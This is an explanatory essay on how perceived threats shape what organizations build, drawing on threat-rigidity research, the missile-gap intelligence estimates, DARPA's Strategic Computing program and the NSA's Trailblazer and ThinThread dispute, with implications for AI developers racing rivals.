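# How threat perception inside organizations changes what AI systems get built and deployed

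## What a perceived threat does to an organization

Organizations often build or buy artificial intelligence with a rival in mind. A defense ministry may believe that a foreign state is ahead in military software. A company may believe that a competitor's product is about to take its customers. A belief of this kind led Google and OpenAI to declare "code reds", or internal emergencies. Such beliefs affect what engineers build, how long they test it and how soon it reaches users. Most research on how organizations behave under threat comes from management studies and the history of military intelligence, and much of it predates modern AI.

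A perceived threat is an organization's belief, accurate or not, that an outside event or actor may soon damage its vital interests. When the source is a competitor, an enemy or a foreign state, it is a rival threat. AI developers also face system threats, which stretch the definition because their source is the organization's own technology. For example, engineers may believe that a model they have trained could help a stranger make a weapon. A rival threat gives people a reason to hurry, while a system threat gives them a reason to wait, test and restrict. The companies that develop the most capable models tend to feel both fears at once, so their decisions depend a good deal on which one prevails.

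Capability-first development means putting a system's power and speed of release ahead of testing, safeguards and limits on use. A company can work this way and still run plenty of tests. The best-known theory of threatened organizations predicts something closer to paralysis, even though one would expect a threat from a rival to push a company toward capability-first development.

### Threat rigidity

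In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organizations respond to a threat in much the same way. In their account, attention narrows and people draw on fewer sources of information. Control also tightens, as fewer and more senior people make the decisions. As a result, the organization falls back on its dominant response, the one it has practiced most.

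When a software company learns of a competitor's launch, its chief executive might take over a decision that a product committee would normally make, consult only the two or three people already in the room, and order the kind of product the company has shipped before. The security reviewers would be left out because they weren't in the room, not because anyone decided to ignore them.

*Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) restates the organizational version as a "mechanistic shift", the original paper's term, in which organizations centralize control, restrict the flow of information, rely on familiar routines and conserve resources. Conserving resources matters here because an organization that holds on to its money does not look like one that is racing.

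Staw and colleagues added conditions that later users of the theory often drop. They predicted that when a group attributes the threat to an outside source and expects to prevail, its members become more cohesive, support their leaders, pressure one another to conform, and ignore or play down dissent. When the group blames its own deficiencies or doesn't expect to win, they predicted the opposite, with less cohesion, open dissent and leaders losing influence. A rival threat fits the first case well. A system threat fits neither neatly, because the danger comes from inside the organization but may be a product of its success. It is reasonable to guess that fear of its own model would divide a company more than fear of a competitor would, but Staw and colleagues were not writing about hazardous products, so the question cannot be settled from their paper.

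The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the way close-knit groups talk themselves into bad decisions. Staw and colleagues pointed out that every case behind Janis's theory involved an external threat, so the threat, rather than the closeness of the group, may have led to the bad decisions.

They called the effect two-edged because rigidity raises an organization's chances of survival in some settings and of extinction in others. A response that worked last time may be exactly right if conditions are changing slowly, but rigidity does harm when the change is radical and past experience no longer applies.

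The 1981 paper reported no new data. It based its argument on earlier experiments on individuals under stress (largely from the 1940s and 1950s), research on cohesion and conformity in groups, and studies of organizations in crisis or retrenchment. The concepts of threat and control in these literatures overlapped but were not equivalent, and the three scholars conceded that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked.

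Later work gives parts of the theory some support. Amabile and Conti surveyed 754 employees of a large American electronics company before, during and after it cut its workforce by a planned 12 to 15 percent. Employees' average rating of the creativity of their work fell from 2.73 in January 1993 to 2.35 in July 1994, when the company had made a little over half of the planned cuts. By May 1995, productivity ratings had recovered, but creativity ratings were still below their starting level. This fits the theory, which would predict that routine output returns sooner than new ideas. But the company surveyed different people each time, the study had no comparison firm, and losing colleagues could reduce creativity even without fear.

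The three studies in *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* found that small-group members who felt threatened by a disagreement held harder to their initial views and processed information with more bias than those who saw the same kind of disagreement as a challenge. Asija and Ringov's *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* found that firms at risk of losing knowledge became more rigid in their research and development. It used a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside circumstances rather than the researchers determine which firms face the threat.

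The fullest assessment of this literature is less encouraging. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than four decades of research in the *Journal of Management*, found that the theory is popular but has developed little since 1981, and that researchers using it have not kept to its assumptions and core arguments. The open questions it lists include which kinds of threat produce rigidity, under what conditions, and how the effect works over time and between levels of an organization. Frequent citation is therefore weaker support for the theory than it looks. The theory can suggest what to look for in a particular case, but it is a poor basis for assuming in advance that one will find it.

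### Why frightened organizations spend and hurry

Organizations often respond to a scare with sudden programs and emergency budgets, which seems to contradict the idea that threatened organizations conserve resources and repeat what they already do. Clark Gilbert examined this contradiction in *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a field study that used interviews and company documents to compare how several American newspaper organizations responded to digital publishing.

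The study distinguishes resource rigidity, a failure to change where the money goes, from routine rigidity, a failure to change the processes that use the money. Earlier writers had treated them as one. At the newspapers Gilbert studied, a strong sense of threat reduced resource rigidity but increased routine rigidity. Managers spent little on the web while they regarded it as a curiosity, and committed money readily once they saw it as a danger to the print business. The same sense of threat then led them to concentrate authority in the established newspaper, experiment less, and rely on the people and methods they already had. Several built websites that were in effect the printed paper on a screen.

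Routines became less rigid at companies where managers brought in outsiders while still deciding how to respond, and where they set up the online business apart from the print organization. Staff in the separate venture could treat the web as an opportunity while the parent company, which still saw it as a threat, kept funding them.

So a threatened organization can spend more and become more rigid in its routines in the same year. This is a small study of one industry, and newspapers were adapting to somebody else's technology rather than building a hazardous one of their own. But it helps explain how an AI developer can double a project's budget, halve its schedule and still be rigid, if it spends the money on a larger version of what it was already making and gives fewer people a say in when it is ready.

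Safety testing is a routine too, so if threat hardens routines, its effect on an AI organization would depend on whether testing or release is the dominant one. An organization that has rewarded releases for years and only recently adopted safety testing would keep releasing and cut back on testing. One with decades of compulsory testing might protect its test schedule instead. This is an inference from the work of Staw and colleagues and of Gilbert, not a finding of either, but it suggests that fear of a rival will do the most damage where safeguards are newest.

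### Who estimates the threat: the missile gap

A perceived threat starts with an estimate, and the people who make it may have a stake in the answer. The American "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is an unusually clear example because rival agencies put their numbers in writing, side by side, and later evidence made it possible to check them.

The missile gap was a belief that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sooner and in larger numbers than the United States. The Soviets first successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. In December, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a 1968 retrospective by the analyst Howard Stoertz, preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

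The agencies issued such judgments jointly, as National Intelligence Estimates, and those that disagreed recorded their own figures. By August 1960 they disagreed widely. That month's estimate, which the State Department has published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, laid out three possible Soviet programs. The head of Air Force intelligence favored the largest, with 700 launchers by mid-1963. The director of the CIA chose the middle one, with 400, and the Army and Navy chose the smallest, with 200. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a CIA memo from May 1961, gives the corresponding figures for mid-1961 as 200, 150 and 50.

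The agencies made another estimate in June 1961. The main text of an annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) put current Soviet strength at 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force dissented with an estimate of at least 120, and the Army and Navy with "a few".

The services had largely the same evidence, and they differed most over what to conclude from the lack of confirmed launch sites. The Army and Navy noted that the Soviet missile weighed 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas, and needed railway lines and bulky fuel equipment. They believed American intelligence would have noticed the major construction its launch sites required, yet an intensive search had not found even one probable site. The Air Force replied that Soviet secrecy was extreme and intelligence coverage of the country patchy, so nobody should expect to find more than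 a small part of the program. It counted six areas with reasonably good evidence of deployment and about 20 more under consideration. It added that if some of these proved mistaken, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", and it is hard to see how any search result could have lowered an estimate defended this way.

Satellite photographs ended the deadlock. The space historian Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, dates the first successful flight of the Corona spy satellite to August 1960 and the definitive proof to a mission in late 1961. By September 1961 new information had led the agencies to make what they called a "sharp downward revision" to 10 to 25 launchers, in an estimate the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50. Even the lower range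 was too high. According to a later estimate in the State Department's published series, the Soviets deployed the big first-generation missile at only four launchers in a single complex. The same document gives a figure for mid-1964, so the longer forecasts can be checked too.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force | CIA or main text | Army and Navy | Later finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
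| Mid-1961, as forecast in 1960 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 4, outside the test range |
| Mid-1961, as estimated that June | at least 120 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4, outside the test range |
| Mid-1964, as forecast in June 1961 | 850 | 200–400 | 150–300 | 205–235 |

The Air Force's 1960 forecast for the following year was about fifty times too high, and its forecast for 1964 was about four times too high. The Army's and Navy's figures were also far too high in 1960, but their later figures were fairly accurate.

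Organizational interest fits this pattern. The Air Force flew the bombers and was acquiring most of America's land-based missiles, so a large Soviet force was an argument for a large Air Force. Day observes that Air Force generals could argue the worst case while the uncertainty lasted. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and a low Soviet count suited them, so their being right does not prove that they were disinterested. Organizational interest does not as easily explain the State Department's position. The department had no missiles to buy, yet in June 1961 its intelligence chief put the probable Soviet force at 75 to 125, above the figure in the main text, and insisted that policymakers also hear the largest figure the evidence allowed, 200.

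Interest also fails to explain why nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. Stoertz's retrospective attributes the shared error to thin evidence, tight Soviet security, the shock of Sputnik and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet strength. The estimators would have preferred to give no numbers, but defense planners needed some. The estimators had concluded that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show that there was none. They did receive some contrary evidence. According to an intelligence history released by the Defense Department, a working group formed in February 1960 reported that April that the Soviet test range was the only operational ICBM site, and its chairman briefed the CIA's director. The forecasts stayed substantially unchanged through that November's presidential election. This might be the kind of rigidity that Staw and colleagues describe, though the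 analysts could fairly have answered that they still could not see most of the Soviet Union.

Interest probably explains why the Air Force came out highest and held on longest, but it explains much less about the gap itself.

### Telling fear apart from other motives

The perceived missile gap changed what the United States built. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA retrospective, Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programs at once. They also report that the actual gap favored the United States. But a hurried program does not by itself show that fear played a part, in 1957 or in an AI company now.

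A company may also release a product early for profit, without any sense of danger, because the first product on the market earns the most. Ambition is another possible motive. Engineers want to build the most powerful system they can, officials want larger programs, and either may invoke a threat to win arguments over budgets. Or the threat may have been real and haste a sensible response, in which case there is no distortion to explain. These motives can mix, as when a competitor's successful launch both frightens a company and shows it how much customers will pay.

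Four tests help to separate them. None is decisive alone.

A case of a perceived threat changing behavior needs a dated event after which the behavior changed. The desire for profit is fairly constant, so a sharp change within weeks of a rival's success suggests alarm. For the missile gap, the trigger was the Soviet missile test and Sputnik.

The organization should also have departed from its earlier plan. Checking this requires knowing the original schedule, budget, and list of tests to pass before release. If the organization had always meant to move that fast, the trigger doesn't explain its speed. Programs that the government started or accelerated after 1957 meet this criterion, while those that just continued do not.

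The next kind of evidence is written reasons that cite the threat, preferably in internal documents written before the outcome was known. When the Air Force asked for 805 Minuteman missiles by the end of fiscal year 1964, it gave the Soviet ICBM force as its reason. The request shows how the Air Force argued, but not whether its officers believed the numbers or found them useful. Private memos and sworn testimony deserve more weight here than speeches or budget requests.

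The remaining test is to check later whether the threat was as large as people believed. This requires a source with no stake in the answer, such as the satellite photographs of 1961. A belief can fail this check and still have been reasonable, so it is fair to compare it with the evidence people had at the time as well as with the truth. The check may also come too late to affect the decision. For Soviet missiles it took four years, and by then the American programs were well under way.

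## DARPA's Strategic Computing program and the fear of Japan, 1983 to 1993

The Sputnik launch that fed fears of a missile gap also led President Eisenhower to create the agency now called DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. DARPA pays universities and companies to explore technologies that the armed services neglect, partly so that no other country can surprise the United States with them. In 1983 it won money from Congress for Strategic Computing, a program to build machines that could see, understand speech and plan. Rivalry with Japan, an ally, did more to win that money than rivalry with any other country.

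### The Fifth Generation project

Engineers then counted computers in generations, from vacuum tubes through transistors and integrated circuits to the very dense chips of the early 1980s. Japan unveiled its plan for a fifth generation in the autumn of 1981 and launched the project in 1982. The new machines were meant to process knowledge instead of data. A user would supply facts and rules, and many processors working at once would deduce the answer.

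The project was small. *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, by the AI researcher John McCarthy (1983), put its staff at about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35 and on three-year loans from Japanese computer companies. The staff held open conferences and published a journal, both in English, and welcomed foreign visitors, including McCarthy. A later history by Colin Garvey calls the project the first large national AI project free of both military influence and the profit motive. It aimed at public goods and planned no commercial products.

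Many American computer experts nevertheless presented Japan's Fifth Generation computing project as an economic threat. The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the science writer Pamela McCorduck and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. They argued that such software would dominate computing by the 1990s and that the United States would be in deep trouble without an organized effort to compete. Feigenbaum took the warning to Congress and suggested DARPA as one agency that could respond (Roland and Shiman, 2002, *Strategic Computing*). DARPA had long funded his research, so he had a stake in the warning, much as the Air Force had a stake in a high count of Soviet missiles, though this doesn't mean he was insincere.

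Recent experience made the alarm plausible. Japanese firms had overtaken American makers of memory chips within a decade and had taken the lead in car production. It was doubtful, though, that success in chips would lead to success in artificial intelligence. McCarthy agreed that expert systems would grow in importance and thought Japan's other computer research very competitive. But some of the project's goals, such as common-sense reasoning, required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked at the project, he learned that nobody was working on common sense. He also objected to the "apocalyptic language" of a fight that only one country's computer industry could survive.

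McCarthy also had a stake, since common-sense reasoning was his own field and he wanted the government to fund proposals from individual researchers rather than one grand plan. But his points about the project's size and openness did not depend on anyone's forecast, and Garvey's history supports the one about openness.

### What DARPA's managers believed

Strategic Computing began with Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn thought that low budgets in the 1970s had held the field back, and that chips, computer designs and AI software were all ready for rapid progress. He proposed a new program to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its Fifth Generation computer project. In their history of the program, Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

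Cooper did not consider the Fifth Generation a major danger. He thought the Japanese mainly wanted machines that could translate and had chosen a poor technical path. He and Kahn later visited Japan and came back convinced it was far behind the United States. Yet Kahn cited competition with Japan to justify the spending in his first written proposal, in September 1982. He warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

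Kahn's draft of May 1983 replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the outside threat and put new emphasis on chips that could survive a nuclear explosion. The research he wanted to fund stayed largely the same, which makes it hard to believe that fear of either country had produced the program.

Congress cared more about Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended that DARPA spend substantially more. Cooper did not raise his request, but he did use Japan to argue for it. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told the historians, and he said he had used the point "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He also said he had gone to Japan to gather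 material for the argument. President Reagan signed the program's first appropriation on December 8, 1983.

Cooper's account calls for some caution because he gave it years later, when it had become easy to doubt the Fifth Generation, and he may have preferred saying he manipulated Congress to admitting he had been wrong. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but never gave them full access to its records, and it withdrew its funding before they finished. Still, Cooper's account runs against his own interest, and the drafts support it.

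Other people involved do seem to have been afraid. Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, took the Fifth Generation very seriously. So did Michael Dertouzos, director of the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who wrote to the heads of American computer companies to alarm them. Partly in response, a group of companies set up a joint research corporation, and in 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust penalties that such ventures risked. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes a wider American "paranoia" about Japan, worsened by the recession of the early 1980s. Cooper could use the threat because people he needed to persuade already believed in it.

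### The case DARPA put in writing

DARPA published its plan, *Strategic Computing*, in October 1983. Its argument, which does not name Japan, is about using smarter weapons to defend against the superior numbers of "massed forces", a common way of describing the larger Soviet army.

DARPA's main military argument was that computers with fixed logic would keep failing when surprised as battles grew faster and less predictable, and that only machines able to reason could adapt. It told the story of a radar that tracked aircraft automatically in a recent war. The opposing side, which owned the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar wavered around the midpoint between them until it had lost all four. The forces in the field could not correct the software themselves, so programmers at home had to write a fix and fly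 it out, which took several days.

DARPA made an economic argument as well as a military one. It repeated the case about Japanese competition without mentioning Japan, predicting "enormous new commercial markets" if the United States competed aggressively, with benefits for the computer, car, aerospace and consumer electronics industries.

DARPA based the budget on the size of earlier research efforts, not on an estimate of what any rival was doing. It wanted about ten groups to develop technologies and another five to ten to develop applications, each with at least 100 professionals working for eight to ten years, for a total of 1,500 to 2,000 people. DARPA put the cost at roughly $150 million a year near the peak, or $75,000 to $100,000 a person. It asked for $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third, and expected to spend about $600 million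 over five years. By Roland and Shiman's count, the program spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, more than DARPA's computing office had spent in its first two decades.

### How the military applications took over

Kahn had wanted to improve the underlying technology and let uses emerge from it, but Cooper believed that Congress would fund only visible products with set dates. While Kahn was in the hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to DARPA, lead a rewrite of the plan. In her version, the military applications set the requirements for the AI software, which set those for the computers, which in turn set those for the chips. Kahn's list of AI topics shrank from sixteen in September 1982 to twelve in May 1983 and four that October.

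This resembles the narrowing that Staw and colleagues expect of threatened organizations, but Cooper narrowed the program to sell it, and he consulted widely while doing so.

DARPA chose systems that would involve the Army, Navy and Air Force, rather than basing the choice on a study of enemy weapons. Kahn first proposed an underwater robot, but the Navy was already doing secret research of that kind, so he reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the Army. The table compares the performance DARPA thought each system would need with the state of the art in 1983.

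| System | Service | Intended job | Expert-system rules | Computing needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Scout up to 50 km cross-country, at up to 60 km/h | 6,500 | 10–100 billion instructions a second |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Monitor the aircraft, assess threats and revise plans | Several thousand for basic flight systems alone | Rule processing about 100 times faster than in 1983 |
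| Battle management | Navy | Forecast enemy action, compare responses and draft orders | 20,000 | About 10 billion instructions a second |
| Existing technology, 1983 | – | – | About 2,000 | 30–40 million instructions a second |

### What the demonstrations achieved

The land vehicle had to recognize a road from camera images, plan a route and avoid obstacles. DARPA reported that, at the start of the program, a university robot needed fifteen minutes of computing for every meter it traveled down a corridor. Clint Kelly, who managed the vehicle program, asked vision researchers what progress they could promise and then, by his own account, added about twenty percent. They objected, and he settled for a schedule they still thought was too hard.

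DARPA gave the main contract to the aerospace company Martin Marietta in August 1984. Late that year DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Roland and Shiman suspect the agency wanted a result in time for congressional budget hearings. With so little time, Martin's engineers bought mostly existing components, including an image processor they chose more for its availability than its quality.

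The vehicle passed, covering 1,016 meters of generally straight, paved road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometers an hour. The rules allowed it to drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance, but it steered by vision for 870 meters, or 86 percent. The software rejected or replaced the vision system's output eighteen times, mostly for stretches of less than a meter. DARPA said the vehicle was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. In November 1985, with a laser scanner added and no blind driving allowed, it passed a harder test. It had to drive at 10 kilometers an hour on a straight stretch and 3 on a sharp curve, then turn around and repeat the course in the other direction.

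These were real advances, but the tests were far easier than scouting across open country at 60 kilometers an hour. Carnegie Mellon University tested road-following software on a separate vehicle. The system sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, and researchers marked the edges of the asphalt with masking tape. By 1987 DARPA's planners had dropped their goal of a vehicle that could scout changing surroundings by the early 1990s.

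The demonstrations also interfered with the research they were supposed to stimulate. DARPA signed the contracts for basic vision work after the vehicle contract, in some cases a year or more later, so the vehicle's builders could not wait for the results. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI research, funded the Carnegie Mellon work partly because he worried that Martin would be too busy preparing demonstrations to try out experimental software. The need to show Congress a demonstration by a fixed date displaced some experimental testing, whether or not anyone at DARPA feared Japan.

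The pilot's associate was to consist of five cooperating expert systems that would handle mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. The pilot would talk to it in a cockpit as loud as 115 decibels. DARPA meant the system to relieve pilots of routine work and said it would not replace them. Air Force scientists ran much of the planning and built prototypes early, guided by a panel of experienced flight crews and engineers. DARPA proposed to test the system by comparing pilots' performance with and without it on instrumented combat ranges.

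Naval battle management became two projects. One was to build a shipboard system that would identify threats to a carrier group and recommend responses. It continued earlier work by Carnegie Mellon on software for running an aircraft carrier. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research who had helped with that software, reportedly answered "none" when a colleague asked how much AI it contained.

The other project served the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. Its planned expert systems would track the readiness of ships, compare opposing forces, simulate campaigns and draft plans. The developers set up a test installation near the operations room and fed it the same data that reached headquarters, but kept it isolated so that its mistakes could not affect real operations. Naval officers tried it under working conditions and reported what needed fixing. Although the director of Strategic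 Computing had used fear to win support for the program, this project was tested carefully.

The technologies behind the pilot's and naval systems had mixed results. Roland and Shiman report that speech recognition and the understanding of written English improved enough to move from laboratories into military and commercial use. Expert systems for particular jobs also improved, but DARPA never got the general-purpose version it had hoped to adapt cheaply from one job to the next.

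### The objection from computer scientists

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility was an early opponent of the program. The group grew out of an electronic discussion of nuclear war at a Xerox laboratory in 1981. Its members feared that the reconnaissance vehicle would become a robot tank, and asked how a computer would recognize friendly troops or children in its path. They worried more about nuclear war. Reagan had announced his missile defense program in March 1983, and DARPA wrote that October that such a defense would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems because it would have so little time to react. The critics replied that nobody knew how to write a program of that size without errors, and that an error in a missile defense program could start a war.

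Severo Ornstein, a leading member, and his co-authors wrote in 1984 that the program combined "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate" (quoted in Salisbury).

DARPA and its critics agreed that existing software failed in situations its designers had not foreseen, as DARPA's own radar story showed. DARPA argued that AI would fix this, because an expert system could show users how it had reached a conclusion and people in the field could change its rules quickly. Cooper told Congress in June 1983 that ordinary supercomputers only performed arithmetic, whereas the military needed machines that could reason with symbols. The critics thought those machines were the least ready to be trusted. Evidence from the next few years favored the critics on this point, since software that worked in one setting repeatedly failed to carry over to another.

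DARPA had a weaker answer to the question of who would decide to fire. At a hearing on missile defense, Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden pressed Cooper about whether a president would have time to approve an automated response. Cooper called the question hypothetical and lost his temper. Biden said he had become convinced that he did not want the program in the hands of a man like Cooper. Cooper privately doubted missile defense and moved much of DARPA's work on it to a separate office.

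Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel also dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software effort for a landmark line of IBM computers, thought the program favored "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". Robert Everett, who had helped develop the American air defense computer network, wanted a better understanding of military problems to come before more computing power. Their comments appeared in a generally favorable report in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money. The outside group's objections may even have helped DARPA, because they raised the program's credibility in the Pentagon.

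### How both programs ended

Strategic Computing faded without a formal end. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, doubted that general-purpose AI was achievable and turned the program toward narrower military systems. Congress cut DARPA's budget in the same period. According to Salisbury, managers wrote but never released a plan for a second phase that no longer treated machine intelligence as a separate goal, and DARPA stopped mentioning the program to Congress after 1988. The program's more successful work, on computers with many processors running in parallel, moved into a government program for high-performance computing.

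In *Computer technology* (2003), a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, John Alic argues that calling the program a failure would be misleading, because it had many changing aims and military technology takes a long time to mature. He also found few civilian benefits. Ninety percent of the parallel computers made by Thinking Machines, the program's best-known company, went to federal agencies or defense contractors.

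People came to remember the Fifth Generation as a failure too. Garvey thinks this misses how unusual it was as a public research project at a time when governments were beginning to leave research to private companies. In 1983 McCarthy had predicted that the Japanese would manage to build their parallel machines but would probably fall short of intelligence, a forecast that would also have been quite accurate for DARPA.

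Strategic Computing does poorly on the four tests as a case of fear changing what an organization builds. Japan's 1981 announcement gives it a dated trigger, but Kahn had reasons unrelated to Japan for wanting the money. The budget did depart sharply from earlier plans, because Congress added funds on top of DARPA's existing computing research. A sense of threat released money, as it did at the newspapers Clark Gilbert studied, but the fear was mostly in Congress, and the people who designed the systems did not share it.

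The program's written justifications are the most misleading evidence of its motives. Kahn's 1982 proposal, read alone, suggests that DARPA was racing Japan, but the agency's director was using the Japanese threat as what Roland and Shiman call a "potent political lever". Although the proposal was an internal document, it was also a draft of the pitch for the program.

The threat was much smaller than Congress believed. In 1994 the US Commerce Department estimated the world market for AI systems at about $900 million, with two-thirds of it in North America. Japan had succeeded in memory chips, and in 1983 it was reasonable to ask whether it would do the same in AI. But the Japanese AI project's small staff and lack of commercial plans were known at the time, and DARPA's managers had visited Japan to look into it.

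## Surveillance software in the United States after 11 September 2001

DARPA's managers had used a foreign threat to sell a program they already wanted. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, faced a real attack in 2001, but its leaders had already chosen Trailblazer, a large contractor-built system, over ThinThread, a small in-house prototype. After the attacks the agency kept to that choice, and it also used parts of ThinThread in a way that the prototype's designers had tried to prevent.

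The original choice came from a different fear, that the NSA was falling behind changes in technology. The agency had long intercepted radio and telephone signals, but by the late 1990s the people it listened to were moving to email and mobile phones. Congress worried about this too. The defense authorization for 2002 credited the agency with "only modest progress" in learning to work against the global digital network, the area it considered most important to the NSA's future. That passage appears in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), an audit that is the main public record of the dispute, although the government has blacked out much of it.

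### How the two programs were meant to work

ThinThread grew out of work that Ed Loomis, an NSA systems designer, and his team began in 1996. According to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017), their first prototype was meant to collect packets, the small pieces of data sent over the internet, and join them into readable messages. Software would then pick out the most valuable messages, mask anything from Americans, and delete or encrypt the rest. William Binney, a senior technical official, built the processor that analyzed the collected data and passed on what was useful for foreign intelligence.

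Binney argued that the filtering helped analysts as well as serving as a legal precaution, because if an agency collects everything and dumps it on them, "they can't see the threat coming". The prototype cost about $3 million, according to *Why is Mattis Declaring War on Whistleblowers?* (Eddington, 2017). Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst, read the classified audit as a congressional aide and later sued for its release, so he writes as an advocate for the ThinThread team.

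Trailblazer was a much larger project. General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, signed its charter on March 24, 2000. The charter called for operations "unrestrained by past practices or past technologies" and made the program responsible for changing the agency's culture as well as its software. The NSA planned to build the system largely from commercial technology and add capabilities in stages. The first operational version was due in fiscal year 2009. According to former officials cited in The Vindicator's *Report criticizes project's oversight*, the original plan had more than 1,000 priority items, and the project grew as it passed through three NSA divisions with different priorities.

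### What the agency had decided before the attacks

Trailblazer's charter is dated almost eighteen months before 11 September, though The Intercept tells the story in an order that makes the program look like a response to the attacks. According to Eddington, the NSA also ended ThinThread's development three weeks before the attacks.

The House intelligence committee had ordered an outside review of Trailblazer, the NSA's preferred program. In July 2001 the reviewers reported that it was poorly executed and, in at least one respect, too expensive. In a second review in December, three months after the attacks, they noted some changes in management and in the plan for buying the system. In 2002 the NSA awarded a $280 million contract for a demonstration version to a group of companies led by Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC).

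Trailblazer had no sharp change after the 11 September attacks that would suggest fear had altered the plan. The attacks may have made the program harder to stop, since few officials would have wanted to cancel a major intelligence project in 2002, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

### The complaint and the agency's defense

In September 2002 Binney and Loomis complained to the Inspector General, together with Kirk Wiebe, a former senior NSA analyst, and Diane Roark, a Republican aide on the House intelligence committee. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the NSA, supplied documents. The four alleged fraud and waste, and said managers had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs and altered or suppressed studies. They also objected to the agency's ties to SAIC, where some of Hayden's senior officials had worked.

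Hayden had legal and technical reasons for rejecting ThinThread. The lawyers feared that it would sweep up too much American data, and masking the data afterward did not remove their concern about collecting it. They also doubted that it would work on a global scale. ThinThread handled internet traffic, while Hayden wanted a system that also covered other communications. He later told the broadcaster PBS that ThinThread was no answer to the "volume, variety and velocity of modern communications".

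Tests support parts of both accounts. emptywheel's *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer* quotes a Baltimore Sun report that ThinThread did far better than the existing system at finding threat-related messages in 1998, and quickly separated and encrypted communications involving Americans. NSA evaluators tested it again in March 2002, several months after its supposed end, and found no technical issue that would block it. They did find that it had:

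- no user manual or program plan
- no clear specifications against which anyone could judge whether it was working
- no formal system for reporting faults, so that users had to know whom to call
- too few people with the right skills to install and support it

The evaluators considered the missing documentation and the staff shortage serious risks to deployment, so Hayden had reason to doubt that the prototype was ready for the whole agency. But more engineers and technical writers could have fixed most of these problems, probably at very little cost compared with Trailblazer.

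The auditors largely agreed with the staff. The Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes their finding that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available. They warned that the agency might end up with a less capable system that took longer and cost significantly more. A less redacted version of the report, which Eddington obtained in 2017, describes ThinThread as "less costly and more capable" and ready for deployment.

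The NSA disputed the findings. Its director said the world's most advanced experts in the field had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's actions. Managers added that Trailblazer had already delivered significant capabilities and had aims beyond exploiting digital networks. They also objected to the statement that they had modified or suppressed studies. The Department of Defense Inspector General replied that the auditors had documents supporting that statement but had promised to protect their sources, many of whom feared reprisal.

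The auditors' judgment on cost and capability carries a good deal of weight because they could see classified test results and had no program of their own to defend. But they limited their work to the complaint, and emptywheel points out that privacy seems to have played little part in it. So the audit is much weaker evidence on whether Hayden's lawyers were right about collecting Americans' data.

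The warnings about Trailblazer's delay and expense proved correct. The NSA's inspector general reported in September 2004 that contractors had charged excessive labor rates and that the agency had accepted improperly based cost increases. Technical problems delayed a decision on the program's next phase from December 2004 to February 2005. An advisory panel then recommended a new schedule and baseline, and the decision slipped again, to late in that fiscal year, according to NSA correspondence released with the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit. The NSA dropped Trailblazer in 2006. The total cost remains secret, but Eddington gave The Intercept an estimate of "close to a billion dollars".

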